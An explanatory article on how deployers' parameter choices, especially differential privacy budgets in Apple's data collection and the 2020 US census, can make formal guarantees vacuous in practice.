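# Formal guarantees made vacuous by deployment parameter choices

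## What a formal guarantee promises, and when its number makes it empty

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a mathematically defined property, usually with a number that measures how strongly the property holds. Statistical agencies attach such guarantees to the tables they publish, and machine learning developers attach them to their models, because a proof covers cases that no one has tested.

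Nearly all of these guarantees consist of a property, a number that sets its strength, and a proof that holds for every value of that number. Researchers supply the property and the proof, but the organisation that deploys the system usually picks the number. It can pick a value that makes the guarantee useless, and the theorem will still be true.

In data privacy, the number is the privacy budget, ε, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a computation. A certified radius is the size of the largest change to an input for which a proof guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same. Engineers compute it separately for each input. A per-query failure probability is the chance that a system fails on one request, averaged over a stated distribution of requests.

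### Two ways for a bound to be empty

A bound is strictly vacuous when it excludes nothing. For example, "the probability is at most 1.3" is true of every probability. Such bounds are common in learning theory, which studies how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups and computed upper limits on how often randomly perturbed versions of them would err on new digits. With correct labels, the limits were between 0.161 and 0.223. With random labels, where there was nothing to learn, the central term of the bound reached 1.352, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. Older bounds that depend only on the size of the network do far worse, and on the same digits they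 are vacuous once the first layer has 72 hidden units.

Language models still face this difficulty, although researchers have begun to get around it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) report in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the classic measures of complexity grow with the parameter count and often give trivial bounds for modern models. Their bound depends instead on how many bits it takes to describe what fine-tuning changed. By making that change about 14,800 times more compressible on average, they obtained guaranteed accuracies within 6 to 11% of those they measured.

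The amount of data can determine whether a guarantee is empty. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the prediction loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples and at 20.11 bits with 32,000. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so it would satisfy the bound from the smaller sample.

A bound is practically vacuous when it excludes something but still permits the harm that people wanted it to prevent. If someone sees a 10% chance that a neighbour is in a medical dataset, a privacy guarantee with ε = 7 prevents them from becoming certain of it from the published results, but still allows them to become 99% sure. A strictly vacuous bound is easy to spot because its number is impossible, but ε = 7 doesn't look wrong. Readers have to work out what it permits and then judge whether that amounts to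 the harm.

### Differential privacy and its parameters

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of a computation. The computation has to involve chance for this to make sense. A typical one counts the people with some attribute, adds a random number and returns the sum. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person. A computation A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

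$$P[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the two probabilities stay within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other, apart from δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. When ε and δ are both 0, the output cannot depend on the data. Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that an infinite ε allows outputs that could only occur if a particular person were in the data.

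The second parameter, δ, is a small additive probability by which the guarantee may fall short of its ε limit. Specialists call the guarantee pure when δ is zero and approximate otherwise, and they advise keeping δ extremely small because the shortfall can matter a great deal across a large population. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) warn that it is wrong to read approximate differential privacy as pure differential privacy that holds with probability 1 − δ, and they prove a slightly weaker statement. Their example is a staff survey with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, in which a manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee answered No to a question about the manager's support. Under pure differential privacy, the manager's estimate would stay between 48% and 52% after the survey counts were published.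 With δ = 10⁻⁷, it stays in that range with at least 99% probability.

The deployer also chooses the privacy unit, which is what counts as the "one person" by which D and D′ differ. It may be a person, a device for one day, one record or one stretch of text. An ε without its unit means little, because the same computation can have a different ε for each unit. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines's blog, describes an invented hospital dataset in which a single training run protects each patient with ε = 21, each hospital visit with ε = 7 and each diagnosis with ε = 2.

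Guarantees also differ in who adds the noise. In the central form, a trusted curator holds the raw data and releases only noisy results. According to NIST, the American standards institute, this form needs the least noise and so gives the most accurate results, but many people do not trust the organisation that collects their data. In the local form, each user's phone or laptop adds noise before any data leaves it, which makes the totals less accurate, according to *The Local Model*, a page from the privacy software project OpenDP.

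Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is a local method that predates differential privacy. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* describes a version in which each respondent flips a coin in secret. They tell the truth if it lands heads, and if it lands tails they flip again and answer Yes or No according to the second flip. Respondents therefore say Yes 75% of the time if their true answer is Yes, and 25% of the time if it is No. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and ε is about 1.1.

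Local budgets tend to be numerically larger than central ones. Cyffers gives a conversion for federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. If n participants each add Gaussian noise of the same size, a local budget of ε corresponds to a central budget of roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 participants, a local ε of 10 and a central ε of 0.1 can describe the same procedure, depending on whether one trusts the server.

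### What ε permits, in betting odds

An ε becomes easier to judge when one translates it into what an attacker could learn. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a target is in the data and, as a worst case, already knows everyone else's record. Only two datasets are then possible, $D_{in}$ with the target and $D_{out}$ without. If O is the published output, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P[D_{in}\mid O]}{P[D_{out}\mid O]} \;=\; \frac{P[O\mid D_{in}]}{P[O\mid D_{out}]}\times\frac{P[D_{in}]}{P[D_{out}]} .$$

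On the left are the attacker's odds after seeing the output (the posterior odds), and at the far right are the odds before (the prior odds). The ratio between them compares the probability of the same output under two datasets that differ in one person, and pure differential privacy caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$. The posterior odds are therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the prior odds. An attacker who starts with probability p can reach at most

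$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

Kazan and colleagues also prove the converse, that a computation satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if it always keeps such attackers within this limit and the matching lower one.

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1 the odds can rise to 2.718/9, or 0.302, and the probability to 0.302/1.302, about 23%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column applies another result from Kazan and colleagues, that an attacker's probability can move by at most $(e^{\varepsilon/2}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon/2}+1)$ from any starting point.

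| ε | Most the odds can multiply by | Highest posterior from a 10% prior | Largest rise from any prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 24 points |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 85 points |
| 7 | 1,097 | 99% | 94 points |

At ε = 7, an attacker's confidence can rise from about 3% to about 97% in the worst case. Identification remains possible even in the top row, although NIST, in announcing its guidelines on the subject, gives the example of a software vendor who might guarantee that it is impossible.

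These limits concern only what the attacker learns from the target's presence in the data. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, it will change what people believe about a smoker's health whether or not that smoker took part, and a small ε does not prevent this. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) therefore compares the attacker's conclusions with those the same attacker would draw from the data without the target, whatever else the attacker knows. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this kind of comparison to newer variants of the definition.

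Researchers disagree about how to measure the harm when a data release changes an attacker's belief. Kazan and colleagues cite critics who think people should care about absolute risk, and who doubt that anyone minds a large relative increase if disclosure remains improbable. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that a data holder deciding on a release should look at the change from prior to posterior, because that change is what the release adds.

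An example from Cyffers shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose randomised response covers all 3,790 available emoji and returns the true one 75% of the time. This requires ε ≈ 9.33, compared with 1.1 for the same 75% on a yes/no question. An attacker who thinks every emoji equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 3,789 and ends with odds of 3 to 1. On the yes/no question, the attacker starts with even odds and also ends at 3 to 1. The attacker is equally unsure at the end in both cases, but has learned far more in the first. Yet on a yes/no question, ε ≈ 9.33 would produce a false answer only about once in 11,000 times, which gives hardly any protection. Judging an ε therefore requires considering what the attacker could have guessed beforehand.

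### Composition

Most organisations publish more than once, and the privacy losses of repeated releases add up, a rule called composition. If two computations each satisfy pure ε-differential privacy and use independent randomness, the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Each probability can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ between neighbouring datasets, so the product can differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and the pair satisfies 2ε-differential privacy. By the same reasoning, k such releases together satisfy kε-differential privacy.

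Plain addition is pessimistic over many releases, because it assumes that every one of them goes against the target to the full extent. If the deployer accepts a small δ, the theorem known as advanced composition gives, for k pure releases at ε₀ each, a total of

$$\varepsilon = k\varepsilon_0(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)+\sqrt{2k\varepsilon_0^2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

When ε₀ is small, the square-root term dominates at first, so the total grows more slowly than k. Kazan and colleagues calculated the effect for releases at ε₀ = 0.05 and an attacker whose prior is 50%. Under plain addition, the upper limit on the attacker's posterior passes 80% after 28 releases. Tighter proofs about the same releases raise that number to 51 with advanced composition and 96 with an optimal composition theorem, though both allow a small chance that the limit is exceeded.

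Composition matters most where the privacy unit is a day. Kazan and colleagues imagine a subscription service whose subscribers hardly change during the year. It publishes statistics daily under zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant with its own parameter ρ, here set at 0.01 per user per day. For an attacker who starts with 50% confidence, the upper limit on that confidence, which holds with 99% probability, is 83% after a week, 96% after a month, and over 99% after 58 days.

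### A weak guarantee is not the same as a weak system

All of these percentages are upper bounds on the risk. They assume an attacker with implausibly complete knowledge and the leakiest computation that the parameters allow, and Kazan and colleagues note that some common ways of adding noise cannot reach them. Ted observes that the accounting is tight, meaning close to the true value, for a single published histogram. It may be quite loose for a computation as complicated as model training, where better mathematics might lower a budget from 42 to 21 without any change to the program. A successful attack gives a lower bound, and the true risk lies between the two.

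A weak guarantee therefore leaves open whether a system is safe, and answering that question requires other evidence. For example, bounds based on the size of Dziugaite and Roy's networks were vacuous by several orders of magnitude, yet the networks trained on correct labels misclassified fewer than 2% of new digits.

There is similar evidence in privacy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise, with five defences that have no proof of privacy. They set DP-SGD's noise so low that they call the resulting guarantees vacuous. All six methods reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. When the researchers tried to tell whether the most vulnerable examples had been in the training data, DP-SGD protected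 these examples better than any of the other five defences. Whether a weak guarantee is generally better than none is still disputed.

Their results also suggest caution about evidence from attacks. Earlier evaluations of the same five defences had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude, partly because the attacks were weak and partly because the evaluators averaged over everyone in the dataset. Aerni and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd defence to show what averaging can hide. It reveals whether one chosen person is in the data and protects everybody else perfectly. This defence passes the usual tests, and its score improves as the dataset grows, even though the chosen person has no privacy however large the dataset is.

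## Apple's daily privacy budget

In June 2016 Apple announced that iPhones and Macs would use local differential privacy to collect data on how people use them. It promised to learn the habits of large groups "without compromising individual privacy". Under this method, Apple would never receive users' true data. Apple did not publish the ε it had chosen. It said only that it limited the number of submissions in a period, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted data from its servers. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several academics asked for the figures without success.

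### Recovering the parameters

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, recovered the figures from the software. The settings were in four configuration files that anyone with a Mac could open but not easily change. The researchers decompiled the code and traced it as it ran to learn what each setting did. They also typed emoji and misspelled words to trigger the collection, and edited values in the files to see how the outgoing reports changed. They confirmed that the noise added to emoji and new words matched the ε in the files, but found it hard to verify that the algorithms were correct because they had only the compiled program.

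When a user types an emoji, the Mac immediately randomises it and stores the noisy version in a local database. Every 18 hours, a background task selects some of the stored records and writes them into a report for Apple's servers. Each kind of data has a separate balance that limits how many records can be sent. Each record sent lowers the balance by one, and once a day the software raises it by a fixed amount. Apple's engineers named this balance the privacy budget, but it counts records regardless of their ε. A new word with ε = 2 therefore lowers its balance by one, the same as an emoji with ε = 1.

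The daily privacy loss for each kind of data is the ε per item multiplied by the number of items allowed. Tang and colleagues found these values in version 10.12.3 for the four uses that Apple had first announced:

| Kind of data | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints (search suggestions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep links (links to a page inside an app) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
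| All four | | | 16 |

Deep links did not yet seem to work on the Mac, so its actual maximum privacy loss was 6 per day. An iPhone running iOS 10.1.1 did report deep links but sent only one new word a day, so its maximum was 14. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers saw up to ten emoji per report at ε = 2 each, which raised the maximum loss from emoji from 1 to 20, and up to ten records about websites at ε = 1 each. These changes add 29 to the iPhone's daily maximum, bringing it to 43.

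### What renewal does to the guarantee

The software renews the budget every day, so the total privacy loss has no limit. By composition, the rule that privacy losses add up, 30 days at ε = 16 per day come to ε = 480. The 30-day totals are 180 for the Mac as it actually worked and 420 for the iPhone.

The smallest entry in the table, one emoji a day at ε = 1, adds up to ε = 30 after 30 days, which allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of about 10¹³. Someone who initially gave a guess about a user's emoji habits a one-in-a-million chance could end with odds of ten million to one in its favour. Advanced composition gives lower totals when each release has a small ε, but not here, because the first term of its formula is already 51.5 for 30 releases at ε = 1. A guarantee with ε = 30 still rules out complete certainty, but it is vacuous in practice because it allows an observer to learn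 almost anything about a user's emoji.

Unused privacy budget also carries over. Tang and colleagues describe a user who types no emoji for 20 days and then types two emoji in each of ten languages. The software sends ten of them in the first report and the other ten the next day, and each report incurs a privacy loss of 10. The daily figure is therefore an average over the time since the user opted in, and the loss on a single day can exceed it.

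Google had handled repeated data collection differently in RAPPOR, its earlier system for the Chrome browser. Wired's September 2017 article on the Apple study reported that, by Google's own analysis, RAPPOR's ε was 2 for any one piece of data and no more than 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime. The Mac's cumulative ε could exceed that lifetime limit on the second day.

### McSherry's criticism and Apple's reply

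Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told Wired that an ε of 14 per day was "relatively pointless" as a safeguard. He gave the example of a person who tells a health app about a one-in-a-million medical condition, which the phone then reports daily with ε = 14. After one report Apple's analysts could be 50% certain of the condition, and after two they could be virtually sure. The first figure follows from the odds formula, since $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so one report can raise odds of one in a million to roughly even.

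The example makes the system look worse than it was. McSherry's 14 is a sum over four kinds of data, none of them medical. For health data, the Mac files allowed two records a week at ε = 1 each, so the bound would have taken seven weeks to reach 14. Those records also covered only which types of health data people used, not the health information itself.

Apple made a similar objection, telling Wired that the researchers had simply added together the values for different types of data. It said that it used different amounts of noise for each type and that its protection was far stronger than the researchers had acknowledged. It also said that it did not combine emoji data with health data and was not sure how anyone could do so usefully. Apple added that it did not build profiles of individuals over time, that it discarded IP addresses, and that users had to opt in. Aleksandra Korolova,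 who co-wrote the study, answered that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company collecting the data behaves as badly as possible. She argued that Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing, and that someone else might find a way to correlate the data that Apple had not thought of.

Apple is right that adding up privacy losses across different kinds of data can overstate the risk for any one question, since a person's emoji may reveal nothing about the apps they open. But this objection does not apply to repeated reports of the same kind. Deep links alone could add a privacy loss of 10 every day. Whether this matters in practice depends on Apple's other claim, that nobody can tell which reports came from the same person.

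McSherry himself thought that some differential privacy probably beat none, and called Apple's system a good first step.

### The values Apple published

Apple later disclosed its parameters. A sample emoji record in its 2017 technical paper, *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, has ε = 4, twice the maximum that Tang and colleagues had found written into the macOS 10.12 code. If anyone edited a file to exceed that maximum, that version fell back to ε = 1 and in effect kept the record out of reports. Apple said its choices were consistent with values researchers had proposed.

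Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, in a copy archived in February 2022, gives daily limits for each feature. Keyboard suggestions, lookup hints and two collections from the Safari browser each allow two items a day, at ε = 4 per item. Emoji allow one item at ε = 4, and health types allow one at ε = 2. The total across these features is ε = 38 per day. At the health types' limit of ε = 2 per day, McSherry's seven weeks become one week.

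Another version of the same document sets ε = 8 for the Safari feature that learns where people want videos to play automatically. Apple's figures apply to a single submission, which it calls a donation, so readers have to multiply by the daily limit on donations to get a day's privacy loss, and then by the number of days to get a person's total. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Damien Desfontaines converts Apple's figures to ε per user per day. He lists 16 each for keyboard suggestions and video autoplay, and his figures for all features add up to 54.

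The overview also acknowledges that it is "theoretically possible" to learn about a user's activity from many observations. Apple's answer is the ε per donation and the limit on contributions, but it lists only daily limits.

### What one report reveals

A single report at ε = 4 can still hide a good deal, because there are so many emoji. The emoji version of randomised response that Cyffers describes shows how much. With K possible answers, the method returns the true one with probability

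$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At the coin-flip survey's ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, the probability for 3,790 emoji is 3/(3,789 + 3), so the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. The formula gives the other values below.

| ε | True answer returned, 2 options | True answer returned, 3,790 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.08% |
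| 4 | 98% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 44% |
| 9.3 | 99.99% | 75% |
| 16 | almost always | 99.96% |

At ε = 4, a yes/no answer would have almost no protection, while a reported emoji would be correct about once in 70 times.

Apple uses a more elaborate method, called Count Mean Sketch, but a single report is similarly hard to interpret. The device picks one of 65,536 hash functions, each a fixed rule that assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions. It marks the position for the emoji that the user typed, leaves the rest blank, and flips each position with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon/2})$. Replacing one emoji with another changes at most two positions before the flipping. Each change can alter the probability of the final report by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, so together they can alter it by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 4, the device flips about 12% of positions.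 The true mark survives 88% of the time, but it sits among some 120 false ones, and several emoji may share its position. These shared positions give users further deniability, as Apple points out, but ε does not measure this protection.

### What many reports reveal

*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023, an extended version of work first published in 2022) tests whether an observer could learn a user's general preference from a series of noisy reports, even without knowing which emoji the user typed on a particular day. The observer sorts the options into groups, such as emoji by skin tone, and tries to identify the group the user chooses from most often. For each group, the attack calculates how probable the whole series of reports would be if that group were the user's favourite. Evidence builds up over the series because the noise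 is random each day, while the true data keeps reflecting the user's habits.

The researchers simulated 150,000 users for each setting, using Apple's own parameters. For emoji, with ε = 4, the 2,600 emoji included 228 in each of six skin tones. For websites, with ε = 8, they grouped 60 news sites into five political categories, from left to right. The stronger of their two observers also used a million noisy reports from other people to estimate how popular each option was. Apple would have such reports because it collects them.

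The table compares this observer with one who sees the true data. An attack can skip low-confidence guesses, so the score averages its success rate over every possible confidence cut-off. A perfect score is 1.

| Reports from one user | Emoji, noisy | Emoji, true data | News sites, noisy | News sites, true data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
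| 90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 180 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The noise gave little protection for news sites after a month, but it protected emoji use for longer. When a guess was required for every user, the attack identified the right skin tone 29% of the time after a week and 64% after six months, compared with 17% for a random guess. The weaker observer, who did not know how popular different emoji were, was right only 31% of the time after six months.

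The attack's accuracy varied widely between users. After 90 reports, it made no mistakes on the 5% of simulated users for whom its confidence was highest. It identified the political category 91% of the time for users who spent a fifth of their visits on news and strongly favoured one side, compared with 40% for those who spent as much on news but read widely, and 25% for those who hardly visited news sites. The attack's confidence also matched its success rate, so an observer could tell which users to target.

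Gadotti and colleagues gave their simulated users an even spread of habits, so these percentages do not show how many real iPhone owners are at risk. For this reason, they also ran the emoji attack on posts from Twitter users who had used at least one emoji that comes in several skin tones. The attack was right more than half the time, regardless of the number of reports. For the 20% of users with the highest-confidence guesses, it was right 61% of the time after seven reports and 82.5% after 180. The researchers had no records of emoji use in other apps or of real browsing, so the result for news sites comes only from simulation.

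Each of these attacks uses only one kind of data, so none relies on combining emoji data with other kinds, the part of the 2017 study that Apple disputed. The attacks require many reports that the observer knows came from the same person.

### Does removing identifiers solve the problem?

If Apple cannot link reports, the attack is limited to a single observation. In the process Apple's technical paper describes, devices send a random sample of their records over an encrypted connection, without device identifiers or event times. A restricted server then discards IP addresses and any association between records, and shuffles the records within each use case. Apple says it cannot tell after this step whether two emoji records came from the same user.

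Users can check part of this, because iPhones and Macs let them view the records, but they cannot see what happens on the server. Neither Tang and colleagues, who examined software on devices, nor Gadotti and colleagues, who ran simulations, report any sign that Apple links records, but neither study examined the server. If the server began keeping the associations, devices would still send it the same reports. Gadotti and colleagues raise the possibility that a company that has always discarded identifiers could start keeping them for a particular target.

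They also argue that if people do trust Apple to remove every link, local noise is mostly unnecessary, because true data without identifiers would already protect privacy in most settings. The noise can still help, since a rare word or web address might identify its author by itself. But the protection against tracking someone over months comes from how Apple handles the data on its servers, which the published ε does not cover.

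Apple could strengthen the guarantee by lowering ε or limiting the total number of reports per user, but either change would make its statistics less accurate. It could also have an independent intermediary shuffle the reports before they reach Apple, as Apple and Google did for statistics from their COVID-19 exposure notification system. Users would then have to trust that the intermediary and Apple do not collude.

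### Apple Intelligence

Apple now uses differential privacy to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple studies Genmoji, custom emoji that users create by typing a description. Apple queries randomly chosen devices to check whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. For longer texts, Apple has a language model write artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to some devices. Each device compares these summaries with a sample of the user's recent emails and returns a noisy signal showing which summary is closest. The user's emails stay on the device. Only users who share device analytics take part, and Apple says it attaches no IP address or account identifier to the answers.

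Apple says this mathematically guarantees that it cannot discover rare prompts or link specific prompts to individuals, but it does not state ε, the privacy unit or how often the budget renews. The only figure it gives is that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. This is not enough to work out ε, because the random error in a count also depends on the number of devices. With plain yes/no randomised response, the error would be about 100 people both with 11,000 devices at ε = 1 and with 30 million devices at ε = 8.

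Apple did publish ε = 1 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for an earlier feature that learns what kinds of scenes people photograph, though Ted notes that it did not specify the privacy unit. *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, a notice dated 14 September 2026, tells users who share analytics that Apple may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect aggregate trends, including trends in the content that Apple Intelligence processes. The notice does not name differential privacy or give an ε, a privacy unit or a renewal period.

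## The privacy budget of the 2020 United States census

The United States Census Bureau set its privacy budget for the 2020 census publicly, unlike Apple, whose budgets outsiders had to extract from its software. After about twenty months of trial releases and complaints, the Bureau settled in June 2021 on a total of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, the tables states use to redraw electoral districts.

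The Bureau uses the central form of differential privacy, in which it holds everyone's true answers. Federal law (Title 13 of the United States Code) requires it to keep those answers confidential, but mapmakers want counts for every census block. Blocks are the smallest areas the Bureau uses, and one may have only a few residents. The privacy unit is one person's record in the person file and one housing unit's record in the housing file.

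### The reconstruction experiment

According to Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010, which exchanges attributes between randomly chosen records. The Bureau kept the details secret. To find out how well swapping worked, its staff attacked their own 2010 tables.

Every published count limits what the underlying records can be. Suppose the tables for a block of three residents show a man of 40, women of 31 and 67, two White residents and one Asian resident, and no Asian men or Asian people over 35. Only one set of records fits. With enough tables, a computer can solve the same kind of puzzle for much larger blocks.

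John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the results in a court declaration in April 2021. His team had reconstructed a record of the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 308.7 million people in the 2010 census. Of these records, 46% matched a real one on all five items, and 71% did if the age could be off by a year. The team then linked the records to commercial databases that contained names and proposed 138 million identifications, of which 52 million (17% of the population) were correct. An attacker whose list of names and ages was as good as the Bureau's own would have correctly identified 179 million people.

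Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau had not checked how many matches guesswork would produce. They likened the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated residents by drawing ages and sexes at random and giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block. They estimated that about 41% of these simulated people would match a real resident, so chance could explain most of the Bureau's 46%.

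Abowd and colleagues responded in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They showed that, with ages grouped as in the block tables, an attacker could confirm from published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. The attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people in those blocks who were the only ones of their age and sex in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. Ruggles and Van Riper's guessing rule would get every one of them wrong. Their criticism therefore weakens the headline percentage but does not account for the attack's accuracy on the people most exposed.

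There is little evidence that anyone used such an attack to harm people. Desfontaines writes that demographers have admitted to commonly reconstructing records, and he calls it an open secret that political operatives did so to draw favourable districts.

He also says the Bureau tried several remedies and adopted differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other remedies that stopped the attack. By his account, the Bureau then chose the parameters to keep the statistics as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, and did not aim for a strong provable guarantee.

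### How the TopDown algorithm spends the budget

The Bureau's TopDown algorithm first counts the people in each block who have each combination of characteristics. The redistricting data allow 2,016 combinations: eight types of living quarters, two age groups (under 18 or not), two ethnicities and 63 combinations of races. The algorithm then sums the blocks into larger areas and adds random whole-number noise to selected totals for every area (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023, *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File*).

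The noisy totals are inconsistent with one another, and some are negative. The algorithm corrects them from the top down. It finds non-negative whole numbers for the nation that best fit the noisy national totals, then finds numbers for the states that add up to the national ones, and continues down to the blocks. Finally, it turns the block counts into a file of artificial individual records, from which the Bureau makes its tables. These corrections rely only on the noisy totals and some figures that the Bureau publishes exactly, so they use no more of the privacy budget.

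Each person counts once at every level, so the losses at the different levels add up. The Bureau keeps its accounts in ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, because ρ adds up exactly when noise has this bell-shaped form. For the persons file it set ρ = 2.56, which corresponds to ε = 17.14 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Its published settings from June 2021 divided ρ as follows:

| Geographic level | Share of the persons budget |
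|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% |
| State | 35.1% |
| County | 10.9% |
| Tract (typically a few thousand people) | 16.8% |
| Block group | 30.6% |
| Block | 4.0% |

Within each level, the algorithm divides the budget again among queries, such as total population or race by ethnicity. Changing one record moves one person between two cells of a table, which gives the noise on each count a variance of 1/ρ. If the algorithm spent the whole block share, ρ ≈ 0.10, on a single table, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about three people. It actually divides this share among several tables, so each gets more noise. The Bureau could accept this at block level because mapmakers combine many blocks into a district, and the block counts have to add up to the more accurate totals for the larger areas that contain them.

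### From 4.0 to 17.14

The budget grew more than fourfold between the early trial data and the final release. The last column gives the odds factor, $e^{\varepsilon}$, for the persons file, ignoring δ.

| Release | ε, persons | ε, housing | Total | Odds factor, persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations, October 2019 to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 55 |
| Demonstration, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 30,000 |
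| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 28 million |

The Bureau never intended to use the budget in the first row for the real census. In *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), the Census Bureau said that it had tuned the early data for privacy and held the budget roughly constant so that users could see the effect of improvements to the algorithm. The rise from 4.0 therefore overstates how far the Bureau retreated on privacy.

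Census Bureau staff reached the April figures through more than 600 test runs, looking for settings that met a set of accuracy targets. One target required the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area of at least 500 people to be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. Courts use such shares to decide whether a map dilutes minority votes under the Voting Rights Act. The Bureau fixed the accuracy it needed and then looked for a privacy budget that would deliver it, but set no comparable target for limiting what an attacker could learn.

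The April data met the targets, but users still reported that counts were less accurate for tribal areas, towns and the townships known as minor civil divisions, and that errors differed between racially diverse and more uniform areas. In response, the Census Bureau (2021) changed the algorithm and raised the total privacy budget from 12.2 to 19.61. Most of the increase went to total population and to race by ethnicity, in block groups and larger areas. Some users wanted almost perfect counts for individual blocks, but the Bureau refused because this would have made any working privacy protection impossible.

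These figures cover only the first detailed release. The later Demographic and Housing Characteristics File adds tables on topics such as age, household type and home ownership, and its separate budget adds to the 19.61. According to Cumings-Menon and colleagues, the Bureau again started from accuracy targets, which it collected from its own specialists and outside users, and then tried to meet them with as small a budget as possible.

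The Bureau also reduced the privacy budget the new file needed. It made the file agree with the redistricting data, so it did not have to use more of the budget on counts it had already released. It knew the boundaries for the new file's tables in advance, unlike those of future electoral districts, so it could adjust the algorithm's geographic units to fit them. It did this for school districts because planners use the file to forecast enrolment.

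### What ε = 17.14 permits

Under the odds interpretation, ε = 17.14 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 28 million. Someone who thought a guess about a neighbour had a one-in-a-million chance of being right could become 96% sure of it. For the full 19.61, the factor is about 328 million, close to the country's population. The bound is vacuous in practice, so a critic who says that such a budget protects nobody is right about the bound.

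The Bureau's defenders reply that the total budget covers everything on a person's record, at every geographic level, while an attacker usually wants one item. For example, an attacker might know which block group a woman lives in and want to know which of two blocks is hers. Moving her between the blocks changes no count above block level, so only the 4% of the budget allocated to blocks affects what the attacker can learn. With the noise that allocation produces, even an attacker who knew everyone else's record and started with even odds would pick the right block only about 59% of the time.

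A second reply is that adding 17.14 and 2.47 overstates the total loss. Adding the ρ values first and converting the sum gives an ε of about 17.4. More importantly, 17.14 is a bound that covers even extreme outcomes, because the Bureau chose a δ of one in ten billion and ε has to be large enough to cover everything less rare than that. Most outcomes reveal far less. An attacker might know everyone else's record and have narrowed the target's to two possibilities. If one treats the noise as ordinary Gaussian noise with ρ = 2.56, the published data will typically multiply the odds on the true record by about 13, and by more than 530 about one time in twenty. An attacker who starts with even odds and always picks the likelier record will be right 87% of the time.

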